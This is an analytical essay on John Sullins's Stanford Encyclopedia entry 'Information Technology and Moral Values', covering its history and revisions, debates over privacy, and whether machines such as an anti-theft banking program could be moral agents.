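# John Sullins's Stanford Encyclopedia entry "Information Technology and Moral Values"

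## The 2012 entry: its author, its scope and its main argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Technology and Moral Values* is a survey article by the American philosopher John Sullins. It covers the moral questions that arise when people use technology to record, communicate and organise information, and ends with the question of whether a machine could reason about right and wrong. The encyclopedia published it on 12 June 2012, and entries on internet research, social networking and search engines followed that summer. Sullins revised the article in 2018.

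The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a free online reference work. It began in September 1995, when the philosopher John Perry suggested an online dictionary and Edward Zalta developed the idea into a work that its authors would keep up to date. According to the encyclopedia, experts write and sign the entries, and members of an editorial board referee each new entry and substantial update before publication. Under the present *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content*, authors have to answer valid criticism and update their entries, typically every four to five years, and the editors may move a neglected entry to the archives. Sullins's first revision appeared six years after the original entry.

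The encyclopedia saves a fixed copy of every entry on the 21st of March, June, September and December. *How to Cite the SEP* advises scholars to quote from these archived editions, because a passage may disappear from the live version. The Spring 2015 edition still carries the 2012 text. The endnotes by Sullins (2012), in *Notes to Information Technology and Moral Values*, bear a 2012 copyright, and the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *John Sullins (sullins)* lists only two versions of the entry, from Summer 2012 and Winter 2018. A passage a blogger copied in June 2012 also matches the Spring 2015 text word for word, including the statement that Socrates "never wrote anything down himself", which the current version qualifies with "scholars claim".

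Sullins is a professor of philosophy at Sonoma State University in California whose 2002 doctoral thesis used computation to study ethics. Before 2012, Sullins had published on artificial life, remotely operated weapons and the conditions under which a robot would be a moral agent. Sullins has since worked on engineering standards for systems that nudge people's behaviour.

Four terms recur in this literature. A moral agent is something that can have moral obligations and whose actions can be right or wrong, such as an adult who promises to return a borrowed car. A moral patient is something to which moral agents have obligations, whether or not it has any itself. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Machine ethics is the study of how machines should act and how to build moral reasoning into them. One problem in this field is whether a program that reminds patients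 to take their medicine should alert a doctor when a patient refuses. Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, use and treat robots. A typical question is whether a nursing home may give lonely residents a robot for company. Sullins does not strictly separate the two fields, and he classifies a book on teaching robots right from wrong under "roboethics".

### Writing as an information technology

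Sullins defines information technology broadly, as "technology that records, communicates, synthesizes or organizes information". The definition includes even a string tied round a finger as a reminder to buy groceries. Sullins finds no wholly satisfying definition of information itself and offers two starting points. Engineers who follow Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948) treat information as ordered symbols and leave their meaning to others. On a more ambitious view, information makes up everything that exists, or corresponds closely to it. Luciano Floridi's information ethics belongs to this second tradition.

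The wide definition allows Sullins to start the moral history with Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god, Theuth, who gives writing to King Thamus. The king objects that writing will "implant forgetfulness" in people's souls, since they will rely on marks outside themselves. Socrates also complains that a text cannot answer questions about its meaning and only repeats the same words. Sullins thinks that internet search has revived the worry about memory, and he concludes from it that information technologies should help foster wisdom and understanding as well as give access to information.

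Sullins introduces the story with the claim that moving from one dominant information technology to another is "always morally contentious". One dialogue is not enough evidence for "always", and the entry has no comparable discussion of printing or the telegraph. The story is more useful as a guide to the kind of dispute to expect, one about how a technology affects its users' character even when nobody misuses it. Socrates's second complaint is also less applicable now, because chatbots answer follow-up questions, whatever the quality of their answers.

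Sullins distinguishes digital information from other goods because copying it leaves the original in place. Two people can hold the same file, whereas water that one person drinks is gone for everyone else. Sullins infers that, with no physical obstacle to the spread of information, only "appeals to morality, or economic justice" could stop it. This inference is too quick, because easy copying shows only that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Whether an owner can keep others out is a separate question, as economists recognize. Passwords, encryption and secrecy keep people out, and Sullins later describes an industry that sells such barriers.

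### Three functions and the moral question attached to each

Sullins sorts the moral problems of information technology by function. A book records information, a telephone communicates it, and the Dewey decimal system organises it. A computer can do all three, because a programmer can make it imitate the other technologies. He sorts by function because particular devices come and go too quickly to catalogue. The legal theorist Lawrence Lessig had made a similar point about law, that by the time legislators have dealt with one file-sharing program, its users have moved to another.

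On recording, Sullins argues that information about a person should be collected fairly and in the interests of everyone involved. Problems arise when third parties collect it without the person's knowledge or with only tacit consent. Library readers would find it hostile if a stranger followed them and noted down each page they read, and websites do much the same out of sight. Sullins draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to explain why this matters now. Walls and inconvenience used to protect people from the curious. Technology has removed that protection, but personal autonomy and intimacy still require privacy. Storing information on a company's remote machines also makes people dependent on the company, which may lose a lifetime's photographs.

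Communication raises the questions of who may pass information on and whether the recipient can trust it. Search companies keep their ranking formulas secret, so users have no good way to check that the results are ranked fairly. Under communication, Sullins also discusses the "digital divide", the unequal access to information between and within societies, and a conflict between security and openness. Many early programmers believed that computers should be open to all, but good security requires the opposite. Philosophers accordingly disagree about whether computer break-ins can be justified. Eugene Spafford holds that no break-in is entirely harmless and that one could be ethical only in extreme cases. Kenneth Himma hesitantly allows that politically motivated hacking may have some justification, while Mark Manion and Abby Goodrum would accept it if it followed the norms of civil disobedience.

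Organising and synthesising information raises the most distinctive moral problem of the functions, because a machine draws conclusions about people and acts on them. Sullins traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who described machines that gather information, infer what to do and then act without direct human input. The entry takes an example from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. One of the two arrived overseas on holiday and found a credit card not working because the bank's anti-theft program had calculated that a thief was probably using it. The harm was small, but lenders use the same method for larger decisions. A program computes an applicant's probability of default from salary, credit record and local economy, then compares it with a threshold. A similar calculation based on someone's friends and purchases could mark an innocent person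 as a potential terrorist, and the companies and agencies that run such programs usually keep the design secret.

### Privacy as control and privacy as restricted access

The most developed dispute in this part of the entry is over what privacy is. Alan Westin argued in 1967 that the key to privacy is control over access to one's personal information. Sullins infers from this that anyone who cares about privacy should give individuals full control over that access. Most companies resist because they sell information about their users. Sullins allows that the exchange may be fair, since users get useful services such as search engines for free. But on Westin's account, people who accept this exchange are gradually giving up their privacy.

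Herman Tavani and James Moor replied in 2004 that more control can leave a person with less privacy. Nobody can control all the information that a day's activity produces, and people who concentrate on the small part they can manage lose sight of the rest. Someone may carefully check every setting on a phone while shops and the telephone network still record their activity and other people still photograph them. Other people and organizations hold most of the information, so privacy is real only if they are committed to protecting it. Tavani and Moor therefore recommend thinking of privacy in terms of restricted access, which depends on who can get at the information, whether or not the person it describes makes that decision.

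The reply is stronger as advice than as a refutation. A follower of Westin can accept that people control very little of their information and conclude that they have very little privacy, which is bleak but not absurd. The claim that extra control makes matters worse also needs a premise about behaviour, such as that people who can adjust a few settings stop asking what happens to the rest of their information. Tavani and Moor are clearly right that individual choices can't protect privacy on their own. But they then have to explain why companies that profit from personal information would restrict access to it, as their own remedy requires. Sullins has just described those profits, but he discusses no law that would make the companies restrict access.

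The two ideas are compatible. *Privacy and Information Technology* (van den Hoven, Blaauw and colleagues, 2014), which the encyclopedia added as a separate article on the subject in November 2014, opens with both: people value some control over who knows what about them, and they do not want their information open to just anyone.

### The moral paradox

Sullins traces several of these conflicts to a "moral paradox" in what users want. They want information quickly, easily and as near to free as possible, but they also want sensitive information to be secure, stable and reliable. He says that maximising either set of values minimises the other, which leaves designers with uncomfortable compromises, and he calls the values "essentially impossible to reconcile".

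This is a trade-off more than a paradox, since wanting two things that compete for the same resources involves no contradiction. The trade-off is also less strict than Sullins makes it, because encrypted messaging is free, quick and far more secure than the postcard. The entry's supporting quotation fits only loosely. The writer Stewart Brand told a hackers' conference in 1984 that information "wants to be expensive" because it is valuable and "wants to be free" because distributing it keeps getting cheaper. (Sullins traces the words to the *Whole Earth Review* of May 1985.) Brand was describing a tension over price, but designers face a harder problem in keeping information both secure and accessible. Even a medical record that nobody would sell can be hard to keep safe while making it easy for a doctor to reach.

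### From the single user to society

The middle of the entry turns to whole societies. Sullins reports that Shannon Vallor tests online friendship against Aristotle's account and finds that sites such as Facebook can strengthen reciprocity, empathy and self-knowledge between friends, but cannot by themselves supply the shared life he thought complete friendship requires. Christopher Ferguson disputes the evidence that violent games cause real violence. Mark Coeckelbergh replies that it is better to ask how the games affect a player's character, and Marcus Schulzke defends them because a "killed" player can return to the game at once and probably remains a friend.

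The entry discusses malicious software at greater length. Security firms need time to analyse a new virus and send out a fix, and attackers exploit the delay. Sullins and a co-author, Aycock, therefore proposed in 2010 that researchers create malware themselves, under ethical rules, to learn how to fight it. When states write the malware, the problem becomes one of just war. Sullins notes that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, may have achieved what an air raid would have, without any reported deaths, but that such weapons may also tempt states into permanent low-level conflict. The entry's survey of future concerns ranges from synthetic bacteria to military robots.

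### Technology as a tool of moral reasoning

Until the last part of the entry, Sullins treats technology as something to be judged morally. In that part, "Information Technologies of Morality", he proposes that it is also becoming "a tool in moral deliberation itself". He argues that artificial intelligence automates problem solving, that moral deliberation is a kind of problem, and that automated moral reasoning was therefore only a matter of time. As stated, this does not follow, because a method that solves some problems need not solve all of them. Sullins cites two philosophers in support.

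John Dewey counted logic, law and language among technologies, and thought that solving a problem in ethics is like solving one in algebra. Sullins reasons that if Dewey was right, morality may be computable. Mario Bunge proposed in 1974 that moral philosophers should make rules the way engineers do. The simplest such rule is that if A produces B and you value B, you should choose A. With two options, the rule is that if A produces B, C produces D, and you prefer B to D, you should choose A over C.

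A computer can certainly apply such rules, but they do not tell anyone what to value, and they leave no room for the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Bunge's scheme usefully automates the step from values to actions, but the moral disagreements described in the rest of the entry are mostly about the values. Sullins's conclusion about designers is more secure. A lending program reflects someone's view of which risks are acceptable and who should bear them, so the people who build it are creating a moral system "whether they know it or not".

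Sullins then moves from technology as a tool for moral judgment to technology that makes moral judgments itself. He introduces Floridi's model of moral action, in which a program can be the agent. In 2012, Sullins thought such artificial moral agents were some way off but saw strong theoretical arguments that they would eventually be possible.

### An early objection: nothing new

On 17 June 2012, five days after the entry was published, a post titled *No New Thing in the Cloud* questioned whether the issues it raised were new. The post appeared on Double Aspect, a law blog founded by the public law scholar Leonid Sirota. It calls the entry a useful summary but makes two complaints. The first is that the entry covers the moral issues that "a left-leaning intellectual" would worry about in any context, such as inequality of income and gender, and that a libertarian or a conservative would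 have written something different and equally predictable. The second is that technology gives old concerns a new setting and creates few of its own. As evidence, the post cites Socrates and Mikhail Bulgakov's novel *The Master and Margarita*, in which Jesus begs Matthew to burn an inaccurate record of his words, much as someone today might beg Facebook to delete a post.

The political complaint has some basis in the choice of topics, which include the digital divide and the portrayal of women in games. But the entry also includes the hackers' case for decentralised computers and a case for individual control of data, which would please many libertarians, and the blogger admits having no evidence beyond the article. The entry's treatment of Sullins's own work is a better target for criticism. The encyclopedia's rules asked authors to be neutral and to show restraint in citing their own work.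 The bibliography has eight items by Sullins, alone or with a co-author, and the discussion of malware ends with a proposal by Sullins, who first concedes that most specialists reject it.

The complaint about novelty is part of an older debate. Lucas Introna describes it in another of the encyclopedia's entries as a long dispute over whether computers raise new kinds of ethical problem or "more of the same". Sullins partly sides with the blogger. On pornography, intellectual property and bullying, the entry presents information technology as adding easier access and anonymity to long-standing disputes. Both of the blogger's examples concern recording and communicating, where the problems do continue older ones. Neither involves the third function. Matthew's goat-skin manuscript could misreport what Jesus had said, but it could not use a person's records to judge him a risk and cut off his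 credit, as a computer can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Wiener foresaw during the Second World War that machines of this sort would bring a mass of new ethical challenges. The worry was therefore some seventy years old by 2012, though the machines that made it a practical concern were much newer. The post itself ends in doubt, suggesting that new problems may exist and that people are too busy with the old ones to notice.

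## The case for artificial moral agents

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sullins writes that the anti-theft program that blocked a traveller's bank card made decisions that harmed the person "it was trying to help". In the last part of the entry, he considers whether a machine could literally make decisions or try to help someone.

Philosophers use the term "artificial moral agent" in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a machine qualifies if its own actions can do good or harm. In the stronger sense, it must also have obligations and be accountable for what it does. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same term for both.

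### From solving problems to doing wrong

If Dewey and Bunge are right that a moral problem is like one in algebra or engineering, a computer may be able to solve it. At most, this shows that a machine could work out moral answers. It could do so without having any duties, just as a tax program calculates what people owe without owing anything itself.

Sullins also cites Patrick Grim, who has long argued that philosophers should use computers to automate and illustrate their thought experiments, and Peter Danielson and others, who have used simple programs to study how cooperation emerges. (Sullins dates Danielson's work on the subject from a 1998 book, but Danielson's *Artificial Morality* came out in 1992.) In a typical model, programs meet repeatedly and each chooses whether to help the other or cheat. The modeller copies the programs that score well into the next round, and under some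 conditions the ones that return favours spread. Such a model can show how cooperation might arise among agents that nobody has taught to be good, but it doesn't show that the programs are good, because simulating cooperation doesn't make them so.

Philosophers traditionally divide evil into moral evil, such as war and torture, which people cause, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. In *Artificial Evil* (2001), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that autonomous programs have produced a third, hybrid class. The blocked card is a mild example, since nobody meant to harm the traveller, but the harm didn't have a natural cause either. According to the entry, they also hold that artificial agents can suffer evil as well as commit it, and that evil is something like the irretrievable loss of information.

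This measure doesn't fit the card example. The program destroyed no information when it refused the charges, and probably added a record to the bank's files, but it still did harm. Wiping a disk full of stolen passwords does good, even though it destroys information. Floridi has a partial answer, because he came to use "information" in an unusual sense. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2003), he calls anything an information object if one considers it as a bundle of properties and ways of behaving, and warns readers not to confuse this with information in computation theory's sense. (Sullins introduces the idea as information "as it is used in the theory of computation", which invites the confusion.) In Floridi's sense the traveller is an information object too, and stranding someone abroad may count as damage. But Floridi then needs a way to tell which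 changes to a person are damage, and it is hard to see how to do that without ordinary ideas about what is bad for people.

### Floridi's seven parts

The 2003 paper takes its method from object-oriented programming, in which each object combines data with the operations it can perform. Floridi's example is a chess pawn. Its data include its colour and position, and its operations are its permitted moves. A cork can replace the wooden piece without affecting the game. Floridi describes a moral action in the same terms, as a series of messages from one object to another, and divides it into seven parts. The case of the blocked card has all seven. The anecdote is short, so some details in the table are based on how such programs generally work.

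| Part of the model | In the case of the blocked card |
|---|---|
| 1. The moral agent | The anti-theft program |
| 2. The moral patient | The traveller |
| 3. The moral action, as an interaction between them | The messages that refuse the charges |
| 4. The agent's personal frame of information (the "shell") | Patterns learned from past thefts, and the level of risk at which the program refuses |
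| 5. Factual information about the situation | The place, time and amount of each charge |
| 6. The general environment (the "infosphere") | The bank, its customers, shops and payment networks |
| 7. The particular situation (the "envelope") | This customer's attempts to pay, overseas, on this holiday |

The model helps to locate the mistake. The program's rules may have been reasonable, but the fifth part was at fault because the program had no information that the customer was on holiday. The model does not establish that the program is a moral agent, though. It includes an agent but, as Sullins observes, does not specify whether that agent is natural or artificial, so the bank could fill the role just as well. In this paper, Floridi argues instead that information objects can be moral patients, and he refers readers to his work with Sanders for the claim that they can be agents.

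The argument about moral patients begins with Kant, who thought that only rational beings have moral worth in themselves. Floridi imagines a woman, Mary, who is born brain-dead and will never be capable of free choice. Most people would still give Mary some respect, which is hard to explain with Kant's theory. Floridi answers that Mary still has attributes she shares with wider classes of things, such as living organisms. He sees no good reason to limit moral worth to living things, and concludes that everything that exists has some minimal worth, which other considerations can override.

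The final step is the weakest. There is a good reason to stop at beings that can feel, since what happens to them matters to them, while nothing matters to a customer record. Floridi could reply that Mary, who was born brain-dead, cannot feel either, but he himself suggests respecting her as an organism "capable of feelings". People's respect for Mary may show that worth doesn't depend on feeling. It may equally come from her family's attachment to her or from her being human, and neither is a reason to respect a customer record.

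### Two tests for a moral agent

The main argument for machines as agents is in a paper that Sullins cites but does not explain. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), set three criteria for an agent:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

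In the weaker sense, a moral agent is any agent that can act for good or evil, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. The anti-theft program plausibly qualifies. It responds to each request for payment, and it could revise a customer's risk score when no requests are coming in. Sullins notes that programs of this type typically learn from the results of their earlier decisions.

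Whether something meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer takes into account. For example, Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. The operator removed beads after a loss and added them after a win or a draw, so the machine gradually stopped making losing moves. Someone who watches only the games sees a player that changes its strategy. If the observer can also see the beads, they find a single fixed rule for updating them, so at that level the machine is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. The anti-theft program would likewise be an agent to the traveller and a mechanism to the engineers who can read its code. It would be strange if a bank could make a program stop being a moral agent by publishing its code. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels suit a given purpose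 better than others, but they must then explain why the traveller's level is the right one for ethics when the engineers know more.

Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for an anti-theft program is never to refuse a rightful owner, practically every such program is evil. A bank could set a more tolerant threshold, but people would have to decide how many wrongly refused customers are acceptable, and their decision would be the moral judgement that mattered.

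Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this approach but sets stricter conditions. A robot has to be autonomous, behave intentionally and be in a position of responsibility. It is autonomous, in the engineering sense, if nobody else directly controls it. The anti-theft program is autonomous in this sense because no one at the bank had to approve the refusal.

Intentionality is a harder condition for the bank's program to meet. Sullins requires only behaviour so complex that observers are forced to explain it by a disposition to do good or harm, whether or not there are real intentions behind it. Nobody is forced to explain the program's behaviour that way, though it is natural to say that it was trying to help. A bank employee can fully explain what it did by saying that charges from an unusual country pushed the score over the limit. The program has the same difficulty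 with responsibility, which requires that its behaviour make sense only if it has a duty to someone. Sullins's example is a robot nurse whose conduct people can explain only by ascribing to it a belief that it must care for its patients. The program's conduct makes just as much sense as a way of limiting the bank's losses.

The program is therefore a moral agent for Floridi and Sanders but not a full one for Sullins. He suggests treating machines that are not full moral agents somewhat like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to their owners and operators. On this view, the traveller should complain to the bank, which seems right. His condition about intentions is less useful now than it was in 2006. It is very hard to avoid talking about intentions when a chatbot apologises and offers to help, so the condition excludes fewer machines.

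Sullins also answers the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who denies that robots can ever be moral agents. Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI to hold a globe, which stood for a good act, or drop it, which stood for a bad one. PERI does what its program dictates. A random element would make it less predictable, but PERI still would not be making the decision. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way, so the argument would disqualify people too. This is a fair reply, since philosophers have long raised the same dilemma about human free will. It answers Bringsjord's objection but does not show that robots can be moral agents.

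### The exchange with Gelernter

David Gelernter, a professor at Yale, wrote in 2007 about machines that could converse like people but were not conscious. According to the entry, he held that nobody would have grounds for treating such a machine as "a being toward which you have moral duties". Sullins takes this to mean that moral agency requires consciousness, and he disagrees. He says that animals and other living and nonliving things around us must have certain moral rights, and that a machine that could pass for human in conversation would have duties as well as rights, whether or not it was conscious.

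This reply doesn't answer Gelernter's point. The sentence Sullins quotes is about duties to a machine, and so about whether it is a moral patient. Animals' rights show that animals are patients, but could show that agency is possible without consciousness only if animals were unconscious agents. Elsewhere Sullins grants that a guide dog probably has some sort of consciousness, and denies that autonomy alone makes animals responsible agents. Nonliving things are a better example. If a mountain has rights, then patients need not be conscious. But anyone who agrees with Gelernter will deny that mountains have rights, and Sullins doesn't argue here that they do. If it worked, Floridi's information ethics would provide such an argument.

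Sullins says more about animals in his 2006 paper. He counts dogs as a technology because people have bred them for human purposes, and he argues that a good guide dog deserves moral praise along with its trainer. One reason he gives is that things that do their job well share the moral value of what they help to achieve, but by that standard a good white cane deserves praise too. His other reason is that a dog has its own wants and well-being, which give it a claim to rights and possibly "some meagre moral responsibilities". A robot that feels nothing has no well-being in this sense, so the comparison with dogs fails on a point that Sullins's argument depends on.

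A better argument in the paper doesn't rely on animals. Nobody can prove that another person has intentions in the strongest sense. People judge one another by what they do, so it would be inconsistent to demand more of a robot. Sullins says its beliefs can be "merely apparent", provided they guide it in dealing with moral problems. This argument does address agency, but Sullins treats evidence of a mind as a substitute for one. People credit strangers with intentions partly because strangers are built much like them. If engineers could show that a machine had no inner life, its behaviour would no longer be the same kind of evidence. Sullins would have to add that behaving like a moral agent is all there is to being one, which his critics deny.

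Gelernter's point holds even if Sullins is right about that. Sullins concludes that robots meeting his conditions will have rights as well as responsibilities, but a robot could meet them without having anything to lose. An unconscious program could perhaps owe the traveller a working card, but it is much harder to see what the traveller could owe the program.

### Intention, consciousness and blame

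Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that computers are moral entities but cannot be moral agents by themselves. She works from five conditions that philosophers commonly place on action. An agent has mental states, including an intention to act. The agent does something outwardly, and its mental states cause that act. The act has an effect, and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Computers meet every condition except the one about mental states. Even if a computer's internal states counted as beliefs and desires, Johnson argues, it would have no intention arising from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary, and each has a gun to hand. John shoots and Jack doesn't, because only John forms the intention to shoot.

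Johnson does not think computers are morally neutral, because people design them to respond in particular ways and they go on doing so after those people have left. When a landmine kills a child years after a battle, the intentions of its designer and of the soldiers who laid it still explain why it was there and what it did. She applies the same reasoning to a program that breaks into computers across the internet and learns better methods as it does so. Someone programmed it to learn that way, and designers and users who cannot foresee the results are taking a risk. In the case of the card, the anti-theft program, its designers and the bank would act together. Johnson therefore rejects any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who make and use it. The anti-theft program looked like an agent in its own right because it was described at such a level.

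This is a convincing account of the blocked card, but Johnson's argument does not show that computers can never be independent moral agents. Some computers behave in ways that their programming does not fully determine, and she says that "we have no way of knowing" whether they are free as humans are, which is a reason to suspend judgement. Parents also have children and influence how they learn, and at some point they stop being responsible for what their children do. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), ask whether the designer of an agent that changes its own programming could likewise stop being responsible for it. An anti-theft program is far from that point while the bank can correct it or switch it off.

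Kenneth Himma bases his objection, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, on consciousness. He says a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. This knowledge includes understanding moral concepts and basic principles, recognizing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to believe that these abilities all require consciousness. He adds that moral agents are accountable, and that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

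Jen Semler (2025) replies in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* that something could have all the capacities central to moral agency without being conscious. A summary by the research group MINT lists these capacities as action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler's argument directly challenges Himma's claim about knowledge, and it is plausible for at least some of the capacities, since a system could sort cases correctly and change its conduct when given a good reason. Himma's point about blame is harder to answer. Engineers can retrain the anti-theft program, but reproaching it would achieve nothing. Courts fine companies, which feel no shame, but those fines affect the people who own and run them.

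Floridi and Sanders can accept most of what Himma says about blame, because they separate being a moral agent from being responsible. Himma's argument is a bigger problem for Sullins, whose agents have responsibilities. The roboticist Ronald Arkin complained that Sullins's position "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment". Sullins answered that machines people would recognise as moral equals are some time away, but people should grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. Arkin's worry already matters in practice, because a bank that says "the system decided" is using the program as an excuse.

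Behdadi and Munthe (2020) think the debate is stuck between such rival definitions of agency. They would ask instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume responsible participants. In the traveller's case, this means asking who must explain the refusal, who can lift it and who pays for a lost hotel booking. A bank and its regulator can settle these questions without deciding whether the program is a moral agent.

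### Artificial phronesis

Sullins has since written about "artificial phronesis". Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires when rules do not settle it. Sullins asks whether a machine could have something that serves the same function. He leaves open whether any machine ever will, but holds that a machine would need it to be a moral agent on a par with humans.

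Requiring practical wisdom raises the standard without abandoning Sullins's earlier position. The robot nurse of 2006 already had to understand its role in caring for a patient, and practical wisdom makes that demand more specific. The requirement also moves Sullins away from Dewey's algebra and Bunge's rules. The anti-theft program compares a score with a limit. A sensible employee might notice that the customer had recently bought a plane ticket with the same card, and would call before leaving anyone stranded. A machine that regularly did as well would have a much stronger claim to be a moral agent than the anti-theft program. But Sullins still judges the machine by what it can do, so Himma could still ask what the point would be of blaming it for a mistake.

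## The 2018 revision, robots and autonomous weapons

Sullins rewrote much of the entry in 2018 but left the part on artificial moral agents almost unchanged. The exchange with Gelernter is the same word for word, and so are nearly all the passages on Dewey, Bunge and artificial evil. Most of the new material is about companies that collect personal information.

The revision appeared between May and December 2018. The Spring 2018 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still has the old text. The revised text cites guidance for parents dated 1 May 2018, and Philosophie.ch lists it under the December 2018 edition.

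Sullins has not substantially revised the entry since 2018. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *What's New in the Fall 2026 PDF Library* (2026) lists it under "Entries With Minor Corrections", and it does not appear in the encyclopedia's *What's New* (2026), which lists updates up to 10 November. The corrections add that Twitter is now called X and point readers to the encyclopedia's newer entry on the ethics of AI. They leave some obvious slips, such as a promise to discuss fake news in section 2.2.3, which does not exist.

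### What changed in the text

The 2018 revision narrows the definition of information technology, perhaps by accident. In 2012, Sullins defined it by what it does, so writing counted. In 2018, he writes that these technologies "all have some form of computation at their core". The older definition fits the entry better, because he keeps the examples of a string tied round a finger and a book, neither of which computes anything.

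The main philosophical addition is John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows detailed rules for turning one set of Chinese symbols into another. The person produces sensible answers to questions about a story without understanding the story or the answers. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that good answers do not prove that it understands anything.

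Sullins notes that philosophers have disputed this for decades, then sets it aside because a machine that understands nothing can still raise moral problems. The anti-theft program did so without needing to understand what a holiday is. But the argument matters a great deal to the end of the entry, where Sullins discusses machines as moral agents without returning to it. Himma thinks that a moral agent must understand moral concepts. If Searle is right, a computer could give excellent moral advice and still fail that condition.

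Some smaller wording changes alter what Sullins claims. The older wording in the table comes from the Spring 2015 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2018 text |
|---|---|---|
| Security and openness | Security is "antithetical" to openness | The two "can be in conflict" |
| Social networks | "not typically designed to protect individual privacy" | "not normally designed to explicitly infringe on individual privacy" |
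| Cyber weapons | States will probably use many more in the coming decade | States will probably use many more in the coming decades |
| Progress in AI | "it may be premature to dismiss progress" | AI will become a main source of information technology's moral effects |
| Moral machines | Strong arguments that artificial moral agents will be possible | Strong arguments that automated moral reasoning will be possible |

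The new wording on moral machines is the only important change in that part of the entry, because automated moral reasoning is much easier to achieve than moral agency. The new sentence on social networks is more favorable to the companies than the old one, which is odd because the longest addition to the entry criticizes Facebook.

That criticism relies on what Shannon Vallor calls the "Technological Transparency Paradox". People who favour radical openness expect it to make the powerful more accountable, but social network users reveal their lives to a company that hides how it analyses their data and who receives it. The company, which nobody elected, gains power over people who cannot inspect it.

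Sullins's example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data from a researcher. He says the data was used to target political advertisements, many of them fakes made by Russian intelligence. He seems to merge two separate affairs. The Russian advertisements that American prosecutors described in February 2018 came from the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, and investigators have not shown that the company used Cambridge Analytica's data. The corrected text repeats the mistake.

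The data scandal on its own is still a good example for Vallor, and it also supports Tavani and Moor's case against relying on individual control. About 270,000 people installed the researcher's quiz app, but the app also collected information about their friends, and Facebook estimated that it had affected up to 87 million people. Most of them had never used the app, so refusing to install it would not have protected them.

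The new figures on cybercrime are less helpful. Sullins cites an estimate from the security company McAfee that the worldwide cost rose from $445 billion in 2014 to $608 billion in 2018. He calls this growth "staggering", though it is about 8 per cent a year. He also gives the 2018 figure as "0.8 of the global GDP", but must mean 0.8 per cent. McAfee sells protection against cybercrime, and Sullins asks elsewhere in the entry what the security industry's customers get for their money.

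### Conversation and the Turing test

In 2012, Sullins left open whether AI could ever produce machines that converse effectively with people. By 2018, he was certain that it could "in simple ways", citing Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, though he thought such assistants were still some way from natural, unscripted human conversation. That was a fair description at the time. The corrected text in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy drops the comparison with voice assistants but keeps "in simple ways", which is badly out of date now that people discuss almost any subject with chatbots at length.

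The entry's account of the Turing test has aged in the same way. In 1950, Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. In 2014, the University of Reading announced that a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed because it fooled a third of the judges. Sullins reports the claim and adds that many experts were sceptical. They had good reason, since judges will excuse odd answers from a child writing in a second language.

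Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more demanding test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants, who were students in San Diego and paid volunteers online, played 1,023 rounds. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges chose it as the human in 73 per cent of its rounds. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

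Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human more than half the time, the rate expected from guessing, so it seemed more human to them than the real people did. But when it wasn't instructed to play a character, it won only 36 per cent of its rounds.

This result is awkward for Sullins's reply to Gelernter, which granted rights and duties to any AI able to pass Turing's test. GPT-4.5 passed only when it was given a character to play, and it is hard to believe that instructions about slang could give a program rights. Sullins could answer that the model had the ability all along and that only the ability matters, but then he would have to say that being able to imitate a stranger for five minutes is enough for moral standing. Practical wisdom, which he later required, is a much better standard, and the test does not measure it.

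### What the entry says about robots

Sullins names medical, personal, military and sex robots as machines that already raise moral questions, but he discusses only the military ones in any detail. He also mentions engineers' attempts to build robots that behave in a morally defensible way, and Wendell Wallach's work on how philosophers could help shape public policy. In the 2018 revision, he adds a reference to guidelines on autonomous systems from the IEEE, an engineering association, but does not explain what they recommend.

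Sullins describes autonomous machines as ones that "make decisions with little or no human intervention". This is too vague for weapons. A missile that steers itself towards a ship makes many small decisions on the way, even if an officer chose the ship. The moral dispute is mainly about a narrower class of weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

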